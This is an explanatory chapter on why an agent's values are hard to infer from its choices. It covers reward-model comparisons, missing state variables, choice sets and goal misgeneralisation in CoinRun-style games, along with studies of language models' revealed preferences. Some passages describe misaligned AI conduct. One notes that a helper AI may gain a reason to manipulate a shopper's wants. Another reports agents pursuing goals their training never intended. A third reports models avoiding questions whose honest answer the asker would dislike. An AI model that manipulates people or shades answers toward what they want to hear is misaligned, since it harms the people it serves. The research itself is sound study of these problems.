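An observer can often get independent evidence about beliefs, for example by asking the two donors how likely the project is to succeed or checking which forecasts they have read. The donors' answers are useful only if they are honest and understand their own minds, which the observer also has to assume. Alice, for instance, has reasons to hide both her interest in Bob and her method of judging his cards.

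Another approach is to study an agent's mistakes in tasks where its goal is known. If we know that someone is trying to win at chess, we can see how far ahead they plan and which threats they miss. We can then use this model of their planning to interpret their choices elsewhere, provided they make similar mistakes there. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that servers wanted only to win the game, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer how the servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning.

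Economists more often fix the beliefs and infer the values. The assumption of rational expectations is that people's beliefs about what will happen match the actual probabilities, which an observer can estimate from enough data. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. They also cite a 2020 result by Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord that this assumption can make even the discount factor identifiable, given certain restrictions on rewards.

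An observer who wrongly assumes that an agent's beliefs are accurate will mistake errors of belief for unusual tastes. Suppose someone pays a dollar for a lottery ticket because she thinks she has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, when the real chance is one in ten million. Her purchase implies that the jackpot is worth at least a million times as much to her as a dollar. An observer who assumes that she knows the real odds will conclude that it is worth at least ten million times as much.

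Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption normative when it concerns what someone is likely to want or what counts as approximately rational, and observation alone can't establish it. One example is that people often fail to get what they want but rarely work steadily against it, which would rule out the planner that minimises reward. They note that people routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, and infer that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. These shared assumptions explain how people can judge one another's motives, but the assumptions could be wrong.

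The choice of assumption matters in practice when a helper can influence the person it is trying to help. Suppose a manipulative advert leads a shopper to buy something she would otherwise have ignored. Perhaps she is rational and the advert changed what she wants, or perhaps her wants stayed the same and the advert made her worse at pursuing them. Both explanations fit everything she does, with and without the advert. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a helper that gives the first explanation even a small probability may have a reason to manipulate her, because it can create wants that are very easy to satisfy.

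## Options the agent was never offered

Even an observer who knows how an agent decides and what it believes can learn only about the options it had. Suppose an agent takes an apple over a biscuit and, on another occasion, a carrot over a date. It always takes the higher-scoring food, and no two foods tie. Of the 24 ways to rank four foods, six fit these choices:

- apple, biscuit, carrot, date
- apple, carrot, biscuit, date
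- apple, carrot, date, biscuit
- carrot, apple, biscuit, date
- carrot, apple, date, biscuit
- carrot, date, apple, biscuit

We know only that the agent prefers an apple to a biscuit and a carrot to a date. Six rankings of the four foods fit these preferences. The apple comes first in three of them and the carrot in the other three, so we cannot conclude that the agent likes apples best.

How much one more choice would help depends on which two foods we offer. If we offer a biscuit or a carrot and the agent takes the biscuit, only the first ranking in the list remains. If it takes the carrot, the other five remain, and the favourite could still be the apple or the carrot. Offering an apple or a carrot settles the favourite whichever the agent takes, but leaves three rankings. The uncertainty grows quickly with more foods. Choices from three separate pairs leave 90 possible rankings of the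 six foods, and any of the three winners could be the favourite.

### Comparisons as a graph

A comparison graph has a dot for each option and a line joining each pair of options that the agent has chosen between. The graph is connected if we can get from any dot to any other along the lines. The graph for the four foods is not connected, because no line joins the apple or biscuit to the carrot or date.

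Now suppose the agent follows the softmax rule with a temperature of 1. For choices between two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) describes the model as a classical way of turning comparisons into a ranking. As before, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two scores. If the agent takes the apple over the biscuit 73% of the time and the carrot over the date 88% of the time, the apple scores 1 more than the biscuit and the carrot 2 more than the date. All three sets of scores below fit these choices.

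| Apple | Biscuit | Carrot | Date | Predicted rate of taking the apple over the carrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 27% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2% |

The scores of the apple and biscuit can rise or fall by the same amount without affecting any choice the agent has made, and so can those of the carrot and date. In a connected graph, the scores can shift only if the same constant is added to all of them. In a disconnected graph, each separate part has its own constant, so an analyst has to fix one number per part, as *Semiparametric plug-in estimation, sup-norm risk bounds, marginal optimization, and inference* (2025) points out. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) avoids the problem by assuming a connected graph, which it describes as common practice.

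One comparison between two parts is enough to join them. If we offer this agent a biscuit or a carrot many times, we can work out the difference between their scores from its choices, and all the other differences follow. The same comparison could leave five rankings open for the agent that never made mistakes, because its answer showed only which food scored higher.

A connected graph doesn't guarantee a usable estimate from limited data. If the carrot beats the biscuit in every trial, and no other comparison joins the two parts of the graph, the best-fitting difference between them is infinite. Han and colleagues cite a 1957 result by Ford that a unique, finite estimate exists exactly when a chain of wins leads from every option to every other.

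Estimates also become less precise as the chain of comparisons gets longer. Han and colleagues treat the graph as an electrical network, in which more comparisons between two options mean less resistance between them. Under certain conditions, the error in an estimated difference grows roughly with the square root of the resistance, plus a term for how well connected the whole graph is. Suppose the apple and the date are joined only through the biscuit and the carrot, with the same number of trials on each link. The resistance is three times that of one link, so this part of the error is about 1.7 times as large as for foods the agent has compared directly. We can estimate a preference between options that never appeared together only if each option keeps the same score whatever it appears with.

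### Scores for answers to different prompts

Developers of language models often use a reward model, a neural network that scores possible answers to a prompt. The standard training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes fitting the Bradley–Terry model to such pairs as the canonical method. No pair contains answers to different prompts, so the answers to each prompt form a separate part of the graph of comparisons.

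Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a cooking question at 5 and 4, and two answers to a tax question at 3 and 1. Adding 1.5 to both tax scores changes no comparison between answers to the same question. But a developer who keeps the two highest-scoring answers of the four would keep both cooking answers under the original scores, and one answer on each subject after the change. Comparisons between answers to the same question don't show that people prefer the cooking answers to the tax answers.

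A trained network's scores may still be useful for comparing answers to different prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested six reward models on 378 prompts with four answers each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The 30% of answers with the highest raw scores had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score for a separate set of answers to the same prompt. This preserved the ranking of answers within every prompt but lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33.

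The two largest losses were in models trained on pairwise preferences, so the scores carried information about prompts even though the training objective didn't constrain it. One possible reason is that a single network scores every prompt, so what it learns from one affects its scores for others. This makes the scores useful for selection, but it doesn't make them evidence that someone compared the prompts.

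Ratings on a common scale can supply the missing information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on four rated answers to each of 5,239 prompts. Some models learned only from the rating differences between answers to the same prompt, while others also had to match each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two model sizes, the models trained only on differences ranked answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately, at 76.1% against 75.3%. But when selecting across prompts, they chose answers that people had rated 0.12 points lower on average than the other models did.

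### Clips and complete trajectories

In the reward learning described earlier, where people judge recordings of behaviour, how much can be learned also depends on what they compare. They can compare trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions from a starting state onwards, or fragments, which are shorter clips. Skalse and colleagues show that comparing trajectories reveals less about the reward than comparing fragments, even with unlimited data.

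In the corridor, a docking reward of 9 and a reward of −1 per step differ only by potential shaping. Suppose a person judges recordings of the robot by their total discounted reward, with softmax noise at a known temperature. The table gives the totals under each reward function, with γ = 0.9.

| Recording | Docking earns 9 | Each step costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete: starts near and docks | 9 | −1 |
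| Complete: starts far and docks after two steps | 8.1 | −1.9 |
| Complete: starts far and stays there forever | 0 | −10 |
| Clip: moves from far to near | 0 | −1 |
| Clip: moves from near onto the charger | 9 | −1 |

Every complete trajectory's total is 10 lower under the step cost, so the differences between trajectories are the same under both reward functions, and comparing complete trajectories cannot distinguish them. Comparing the two clips can, because a person who values docking will strongly prefer the clip in which the robot docks, while a person who counts only the cost of steps will be indifferent.

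Skalse and colleagues prove in general that comparisons between complete trajectories cannot detect shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, because shaping changes a trajectory's total reward only through the potential of its starting state. The comparisons also cannot determine the rewards for steps that the agent can never reach. If the person compares only trajectories with the same starting state, the comparisons cannot detect shaping that gives starting states different potentials either. Likewise, comparing answers only within each prompt doesn't determine how rewards compare across prompts, because each prompt is a starting state.

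Softmax comparisons between all possible fragments determine the reward for every possible step. They include comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero, so the log-odds give that step's reward directly. It's hard to see how a person could make such a comparison. Marklund and colleagues point out that people who watch a fragment may also count what they expect to happen next.

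Without noise, comparisons between fragments reveal less. In some environments they still determine the rewards up to a choice of unit, but in others they reveal only the order of the rewards and which are positive, negative or zero. That may not be enough to find the best policy, as the earlier example of squared rewards showed. Choices between lotteries over trajectories can recover the relative sizes of the totals, as gambles did for the foods.

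### Options the agent did not consider

An option can be available without the agent noticing it. Economists call the options a person considers the "consideration set", which may be smaller than the choice set of all available options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

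Suppose her temperature is 1 and the robot initially thinks she is equally likely to prefer the flashy packet by 2 or the cheap one by 2. If she compared the packets, buying the flashy one makes the odds about 7 to 1 that she prefers it. If she noticed only the flashy one, she would have bought it either way, so the purchase is no evidence of which she prefers. The robot could help distinguish these explanations by pointing out the cheap packet next time.

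If an observer sets no limit on what an agent might have overlooked, any choice is consistent with any preference, because the agent may have noticed only the option it took. So anyone inferring a preference from a choice has to specify which options the agent considered, as well as which were available.

Freedman and colleagues simulated the effects of assuming the wrong set of options. In four grid mazes, a simulated person picked the best route from a limited set, with a reward for reaching a goal and penalties for time and for crossing lava. A robot then inferred the person's rewards from that choice, assuming either the correct set or a different one. The table gives the average regret, meaning the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong set instead of the correct one.

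| Did the person's set include the best route? | Set the robot assumed | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Smaller than the person's | 0.04 |
| Yes | Larger than the person's | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Larger than the person's | 0.23 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.06 |

Regret can be negative because a wrong assumption sometimes leads to a better guess by luck. Swapping the person's set of options with the robot's turns the kind of error in the first row into the kind in the second, and vice versa. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel on average if each swap is equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either set.

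The last row includes the worst failures, with a regret of up to 24.7. In one case, every route available to the person was long and crossed a lot of lava, and she took the least bad one. The robot assumed she had rejected shorter routes with less lava, so it concluded that she wanted long routes and lava, the opposite of the truth. Skalse and Abate cite this research as showing that errors about the choice set can be catastrophic. That is true of the extreme cases, but the median regret was zero for all five kinds of error, and the choice sets were mostly random selections of routes.

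Real people's oversights are unlikely to be random. In another maze, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, perhaps because "goal" suggests an end point. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. This small difference caused a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that it may be safer for a robot to assume a large choice set, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But in the peanut example, the robot assumes too large a set. When someone considers only one option, that option can be the worst in the set the robot assumes, and the robot can again infer the opposite of what they want.

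### Forced choices in language models

A language model can't express indifference on a questionnaire that has no option for it. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much this matters for 24 models. They asked the models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, which gave a ranking of stated preferences. They also gave the models dilemmas in which each action favoured some of those values over others. The models' choices gave a ranking of what the study calls revealed preferences, although the models only chose between descriptions of actions and didn't carry them out.

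In the forced-choice version, a model had to pick one of two options. In the expanded version, it could also give a neutral answer, "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and many models often did. In the abstract comparisons, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. Some small Mistral models also gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas.

Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings and measured how closely the stated and revealed rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. When models had to pick a side in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas, agreement varied widely between models. Allowing neutral answers only in the abstract comparisons raised agreement markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Allowing them in the dilemmas too brought agreement close to zero or below for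 many models.

The measured gap between what a model endorses and what it chooses therefore depends heavily on which answers the model can give. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing weak preferences, which forced choice had mixed with strong ones. The models answered without random sampling, so a slight leaning and a strong preference could produce the same forced choice every time. Excluding neutral answers also leaves fewer comparisons to base the rankings on, and if every answer is neutral, there is nothing to rank. A model that answers "Depends" may be indifferent, but it might also need more detail before it can choose, or have learned in training not to take sides.

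Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made choices more consequential by having models do the task they picked. They ran three experiments on 20 models from ten providers:

- The model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, with twice as many items in the longer one. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and others creative, such as writing metaphors.
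- The model chose which of two questions to answer. There were 180 real questions from the website Quora, in nine categories, and 20 synthetic "leisure" questions based on what models write when they can write anything.
- The model chose between two work tasks from GDPval, a benchmark covering 44 occupations, and began the one it chose.

The models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones of similar length, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Nearly all the models favoured the leisure questions, followed by requests to explain a concept or solve a technical problem. Requests for ethical judgements and product recommendations came last. The gap between the top and bottom categories typically implied that a model would choose the top one at least 97% of the time. The models also avoided questions when the asker would probably not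 want to hear the honest answer. Among work tasks, they tended to prefer those from professional, scientific and technical services to those from real estate and retail.

These patterns are stable, but they are preferences among the options offered. No trial let a model decline both tasks, so a model that avoids the longer list of temperatures might still rather convert temperatures than do nothing. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that other features of the questions that correlate with their labels could explain the choices. Several models strongly favoured an option because of its position, so the researchers randomised the order and estimated this bias separately.

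The way the questions were paired further limits the conclusions. Wang and colleagues matched questions by index, which suggests that the first question in each category was compared only with the first questions in other categories, the second only with the second, and so on. The 900 pairs would then form 20 separate groups, each with one question from every category. With no comparisons between groups, a model's choices could not show which of the 200 questions it liked best, although a statistical penalty on large scores would still give every question a score. The ranking of categories would not be affected, because raising all the scores in one group raises every category's average equally.

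Wang and colleagues also gave each model free time without a menu, to write whatever it liked. Of the 400 essays, 84% were contemplative, and the most common themes were memory and attention. When the models also had web access and a command line, their interests diverged. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical visualisations, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

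## Missing information in the recorded state

An observer who knows all the agent's options can still infer the wrong values by failing to record something the agent responds to. Suppose an agent at a junction can go left to a locked room or right to an open one. It follows the softmax rule with a temperature of 1. With a key, its score for going left is 4 higher than its score for going right, and without a key it is 4 lower. The agent has a key on half its visits, but the observer records only which way it turns.

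| Situation | Score for left minus score for right | How often the agent goes left |
|---|---|---|
| With a key | +4 | 98% |
| Without a key | −4 | 2% |
| Both, as the observer records them | 0 (inferred) | 50% |

This problem is called state aliasing. Situations that the agent treats differently have the same description in the record. The agent has a strong preference on every visit, but the obvious interpretation of the 50% is that it doesn't care which way it goes. An observer who was sure that it preferred the left would conclude that it chose almost at random. An observer who expected an argmax agent with no ties would conclude that no score function fits, because the agent goes both ways from the same recorded state.

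That last conclusion holds only for score functions over the recorded state. A score function over a more detailed state that includes the key fits perfectly. But the merged record doesn't determine which more detailed function is right. An agent that turns right with a key and left without one would produce the same 50%, and so would one that ignores keys and responds to the weather. Recording whether the agent has a key would distinguish these possibilities.

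The inferred preference also depends on how common keys are, even though the agent's values don't change. If the agent has a key on 80% of its visits, it goes left 79% of the time, and the observer infers that left scores 1.3 higher.

### Merging different situations

Leaving out a variable can also make consistent preferences look circular. Suppose an argmax agent ranks three foods differently at different times of day:

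- Morning: apple, biscuit, carrot
- Afternoon: biscuit, carrot, apple
- Evening: carrot, apple, biscuit

An observer offers an agent each pair of three foods equally often at each time but doesn't record the time. The agent takes the apple over the biscuit, the biscuit over the carrot, and the carrot over the apple, each two times out of three. No set of three scores fits these choices, because the apple would have to score higher than the biscuit, the biscuit higher than the carrot, and the carrot higher than the apple. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, similarly explains cycles in human preferences as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons.

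*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for information that affects people's feedback but that the learning algorithm doesn't receive. The paper proves that an algorithm that fits one score per option to such data, with every pair equally common, ranks the options by how often they win on average. This ranking is called the Borda count, after a voting rule. Each of the three foods wins half its comparisons, so the algorithm gives them equal scores and the agent appears indifferent.

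The Borda count also ignores how much each choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from user feedback. Most users have high incomes and would rather not see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users prefer other content by 1 point, while the other 20% prefer the grant information by 10 points. On average, users value the grant information 1.2 points more, but it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

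In other cases, the missing variable makes experts look incompetent. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who always choose Treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B for the rest. If 25% of patients have low blood pressure but the data omit it, an analyst using a standard method may conclude that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. The data fit this explanation and the true one equally well, so which is more plausible depends on whether we trust the records or the doctors more.

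A flexible reward function can absorb the effects of whatever the record leaves out. In this example, a softmax model with a temperature of 1 would make B's score 1.1 higher than A's. That difference reflects only how common low blood pressure was, so the model would make bad predictions for a hospital with different patients. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that observation errors, unavailable routes and congestion can all affect a traveller's inferred reward. A driver who avoids a bridge because of rush-hour traffic may seem to dislike the bridge, and a model that didn't include the time of day would wrongly predict that she avoids it at midnight.

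Recording outcomes as well as choices doesn't necessarily help. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) shows that when an unobserved context influences both rewards and what happens next, observational data alone don't identify the expected rewards. For instance, the patients who received Treatment A all had low blood pressure, so their recoveries don't show how well A works for anyone else. The expected rewards can sometimes still be identified if other recorded variables carry information about the missing one.

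### Armstrong's buttons

The missing variable may be a past event. In an essay that accompanies his paper with Mindermann, Armstrong describes an agent, H, that can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1). Someone else controls a third button, X. H starts by pressing B(0) repeatedly. Each time the other person presses X, H switches to its other button. After a large number of turns, H shuts off.

H's choice therefore depends on whether the number of X presses so far is even or odd. An observer who doesn't record X sees an agent that changes its goal for no apparent reason. Adding one bit to the state to record whether the number is even or odd makes H's behaviour completely predictable, but it doesn't determine what H wants. Armstrong gives three natural candidates.

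| H's reward | What pressing X does | Armstrong's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Presses of B(0) | Overrides H's goal | Coercive brain surgery |
| Presses of B(1) | Frees H to pursue its goal | Release from annoying social obligations |
| Presses of B(0) when the count is even and B(1) when it is odd | Changes H's goal | Switching which button gives H pleasure |

Only the third reward makes H fully rational throughout. The other two need a planner that fails to pursue H's goal half the time, so the ambiguity about planners remains after we add the missing variable. A commenter on the essay asks why H's reward couldn't be the total number of presses of either button. That reward also fits H's behaviour, if the count of X presses breaks the tie.

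A similar agent that could lock X would give us more evidence. If it wanted to press B(0), it would lock X at the start. If it wanted to press B(1), it would wait for one press of X and then lock it. With the third reward, it would have no reason to lock X, because it earns the same whatever the count is. H can't lock X, so we can't distinguish between the candidates even from its full algorithm.

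### Memory and rewards that depend on history

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) identifies two main reasons why an agent might need memory. It may be unable to see everything that matters, so it has to remember what it saw earlier, or its task may have several stages, so it has to remember which stage it has reached. For example, a courier at a crossroads turns towards the depot if she hasn't collected a parcel and towards the customer if she has.

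If the courier is paid only when she arrives with the parcel, her reward for reaching the customer's door depends on where she has been. Researchers often represent such rewards with a reward machine, a set of stages with rules for moving between them and for the reward at each one. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer reward machines from behaviour alone, which requires adding the agent's history to the record of its choices.

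A reward can also seem to depend on history when the observer has left out part of the environment. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes an agent that earns a reward for entering a cyan room from a corridor, which it can do only if it has already visited a room with a key. The same move from the same corridor therefore earns a reward only sometimes. Once the state includes whether the agent has visited the key room, a simple reward for entering the cyan room is enough.

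Even the number of goals an agent seems to have can depend on how we describe its state. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, analysed the behaviour of ten water-restricted mice that explored a dark maze for seven hours. The mice could get water in only one place, and at most once every 90 seconds. A single reward function over places predicts the same behaviour at a junction whether or not the mouse has just had a drink. Sheng and colleagues instead used several reward functions and a neural network that estimated which one applied from each mouse's history. With three functions, the model separated the behaviour into seeking water, going home and exploring, and it predicted held-out behaviour better than the methods they compared it with.

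Another test of the model used a simulated agent with a hidden frustration counter. Each time the agent hit a barrier, its chance of switching goals rose by 15 percentage points, up to 90%. The model's estimate of the agent's goal followed the rising counter, although the counter was not one of the model's inputs.

We could also describe a mouse as having one reward function over places and levels of thirst. With suitable rewards, this description predicts exactly the same choices as one with three sets of values, so these results don't show that the mice had three sets.

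### When the agent knows less than the observer

In the examples so far, the agent has had information that the observer lacked. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) distinguishes this from the case where the agent itself perceives its situation imperfectly. Such an agent acts on its beliefs about the state, which depend on what it has observed. These beliefs can be false, or reasonable but uncertain.

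Suppose the agent at the junction always carries a key but can't tell whether it opens the locked room. If the agent thinks there is an even chance that it does, going left and going right have the same expected score, so the agent goes left half the time with either key. An observer who knows which key the agent has will find that the key makes no difference to its choices, and may wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't care about getting into the locked room.

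The same problem affects human feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. People judging it from video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If we match their approval to the hand's actual position, we will infer that they value hands in front of balls. Lang and Forré propose matching the approval to what people believed they saw. They show that people's values can remain partly ambiguous even when we know exactly how people form these beliefs.

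*Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) points out that a learner that knows an expert's true reward may still behave differently from the expert, because it has less information. For example, a copy of the first agent at the junction, with the same values but no way to tell whether it has a key, would go left half the time.

### The same task in a different layout

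Language models can respond to details that an observer wouldn't think to record. Mu and colleagues trained a small model to do simple web tasks, giving it a list of fields at each step, such as the instruction, the state of the page and the available actions. They then reversed the order of the fields without changing their contents, the effects of the actions, the rewards or the reference policy. They calculated the optimal policy for both layouts and confirmed that it was the same.

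The trained model's most probable action still changed in 52.0% of states, and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. Mu and colleagues also tried showing the action menu as a list and reassigning the codes for the actions.

| Presentation | States where the top choice changed | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 85.0% |
| Fields in reverse order | 52.0% | 19.2% |
| Action menu as a list | 9.2% | 86.0% |
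| Action codes shifted by one | 27.7% | 57.1% |
| Action codes reversed | 30.0% | 68.2% |
| Action codes shuffled | 25.3% | 67.6% |

If an observer recorded only the task and the page, the model would seem to make different choices in the same state. Scores that fit its behaviour in the original layout don't fit it in the reversed one, but a score function that also depends on the layout fits both.

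The experiment doesn't show that the model wanted something different when the fields were reversed, or that it never wanted to complete the tasks. The optimal policy maximizes the rewards that Mu and colleagues chose, which need not be what the model values, if it values anything. The model may have had the same goal in both layouts but been worse at reading one of them. Or it may have learned which actions tend to follow text in a certain order, without having a goal at all.

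If the model's failures consistently led to the same other outcome, a different goal would be more plausible than if its errors were scattered, although misreading can also produce consistent errors. Changes in the model's choices don't always make it less successful, since the list format changed its top choice in 9.2% of states without lowering its success rate. These results come from one small model and three families of web tasks, so other models may be more or less sensitive to layout.

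### Finding a missing variable

The simplest test for a suspected variable is to record it and see whether the agent's choices vary with it. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports an example in mice that classified sounds or images by licking left or right. The mice switched between several performance states, which the researchers could predict from their arousal and movements. A mouse might seem inconsistent to someone who measured neither.

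A difference in choices doesn't prove that the agent responds to the variable itself. Perhaps the agent at the junction always carries a bag when it has a key, and it is responding to the bag. An experimenter could test this by handing out keys at random.

The order of the choices can show that the recorded state is missing information, even when nobody knows what is missing. Suppose the agent visits the junction twice and either has a key both times or lacks one both times. It makes the same choice on both visits 96% of the time, compared with 50% for an indifferent agent. But if chance alone determines whether it has a key on each visit, its choices look exactly like coin tosses, and comparing them doesn't reveal that anything is missing.

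When the data come from many people, the missing variable may be who made each choice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks when we can tell whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, forced choices that hide responses such as indifference, or both. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons can't identify the different types of people in a group, and that rankings of three or more options are necessary.

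For example, half of one group might rank three foods apple, biscuit, carrot, and the other half carrot, biscuit, apple. In another group, all six rankings might be equally common. If we ask each person to choose between only two of the foods, every pair splits 50/50 in both groups. But if we ask people to rank all three, nobody in the first group puts the biscuit first, while a third of the second group does.

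Siththaranjan and colleagues look for hidden context by estimating a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single number. They tested this on a combined set of ratings of chatbot answers. Some raters had been asked to prefer helpful and honest answers, and others to prefer answers that didn't comply with harmful requests. The method detected the hidden context without data on which instructions each rater had received, and its estimates were more uncertain where the two objectives conflicted.

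Benac and colleagues estimate how much information is missing, assuming that the experts acted almost optimally. They fit an ordinary reward function to the recorded states, then look for the smallest changes to the rewards in each run that would explain the actions it doesn't. In one simulated task, a hidden variable determined whether the agent turned left or right in a central area. The ordinary reward function correctly predicted 67.9% of the actions there and nearly all of them elsewhere. The changes raised the 67.9% to 99.6% and were concentrated in the central area, so they showed where the information was missing.

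The changes were also larger when more information was missing. They averaged 1.2 when one hidden variable controlled one turn, 1.1 when it controlled two turns, and 2.7 when each of the two turns had its own hidden variable. In real intensive-care records, the average was 13.7 when the method was given only the time and 5.6 when it was given all the recorded variables. Some of that 5.6 may come from things doctors saw at the bedside but didn't write down. Some could also come from mistakes or from differences between doctors, which the method would treat as missing information.

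### The cost of adding variables

A more detailed state can always fit the existing data at least as well, so a better fit alone doesn't justify adding a variable. Benac and colleagues point out that their method could reach zero error by storing the entire sequence of actions as the missing information. This is like explaining the agent's turns at the junction with a variable that equals 1 whenever the agent is about to go left. In the extreme case, scores over complete histories can fit any behaviour.

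Extra variables also leave less data for each state. Every yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, so twenty of them turn one junction into about a million states. Even 10,000 recorded visits would then leave at least 99% of those states without data. Adding history has a similar effect. Sheng and colleagues note that describing a mouse by two places instead of one increases the number of states from 127 to 16,129.

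A better reason to add a variable is that measuring it before the agent chooses improves predictions of new choices. In the mouse experiment, the predictions levelled off at about four reward functions, which is one reason Sheng and colleagues used three. There can also be a theoretical limit to how much history is useful. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* gives a depth beyond which further history doesn't rule out any more reward machines.

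## Behaviour outside the observed situations

A record can include every variable the agent responds to and still cover only the situations that came up. Two value functions can agree on the record's support (the states and actions that occur in it with positive probability) and disagree everywhere else, so more data of the same kind won't distinguish them.

Suppose an agent plays a game in which it runs past obstacles to pick up a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent may get its reward for touching the coin or for reaching the right-hand end.

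| Position of the coin | Rewarded for the coin | Rewarded for the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| At the right-hand end (observed) | Runs right | Runs right |
| On a ledge halfway along | Climbs to the coin | Runs past it |
| Behind the starting point | Turns back | Runs right |

In a level with the coin on the right, anything the agent does is equally probable whether it values the coin or reaching the right-hand end. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is therefore 1. An observer who starts out thinking the agent is three times as likely to value the coin as to value reaching the right-hand end will still think so after a million such levels.

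Potential shaping and unknown temperatures left rewards ambiguous even for steps the observer had seen. Here, both hypotheses give the same reward for every step in the record, so knowing the agent's temperature, discount factor, beliefs and decision rule wouldn't help the observer tell them apart. Neither would seeing each reward as the agent received it. The same ambiguity affects training, because the agent receives the same rewards whichever of the two goals it is learning.

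### The CoinRun experiments

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game like this. The character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and touching an obstacle is fatal. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, rewarding it for reaching the coin at the end of each level. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. This is called goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but seems to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

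Counting coins can hide this failure, because an agent that only runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where it was placed at random, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

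Training on levels that separate the two goals can prevent the failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

However, separating the goals in training doesn't always work. In another game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese at random positions within a region near the corner, so going to the corner didn't always earn the reward. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

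Sometimes the training data don't indicate which new behaviour would be correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, excluding those where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had rewarded colour and shape together, so both choices were equally consistent with that training.

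In a third game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent behaved as if keys were valuable in themselves, going out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest even though half of them were useless.

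### More than one wrong goal

Even after watching the CoinRun agent ignore the coin, we can't conclude that it values going right. The levels end in a wall, so it might value reaching the wall instead. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

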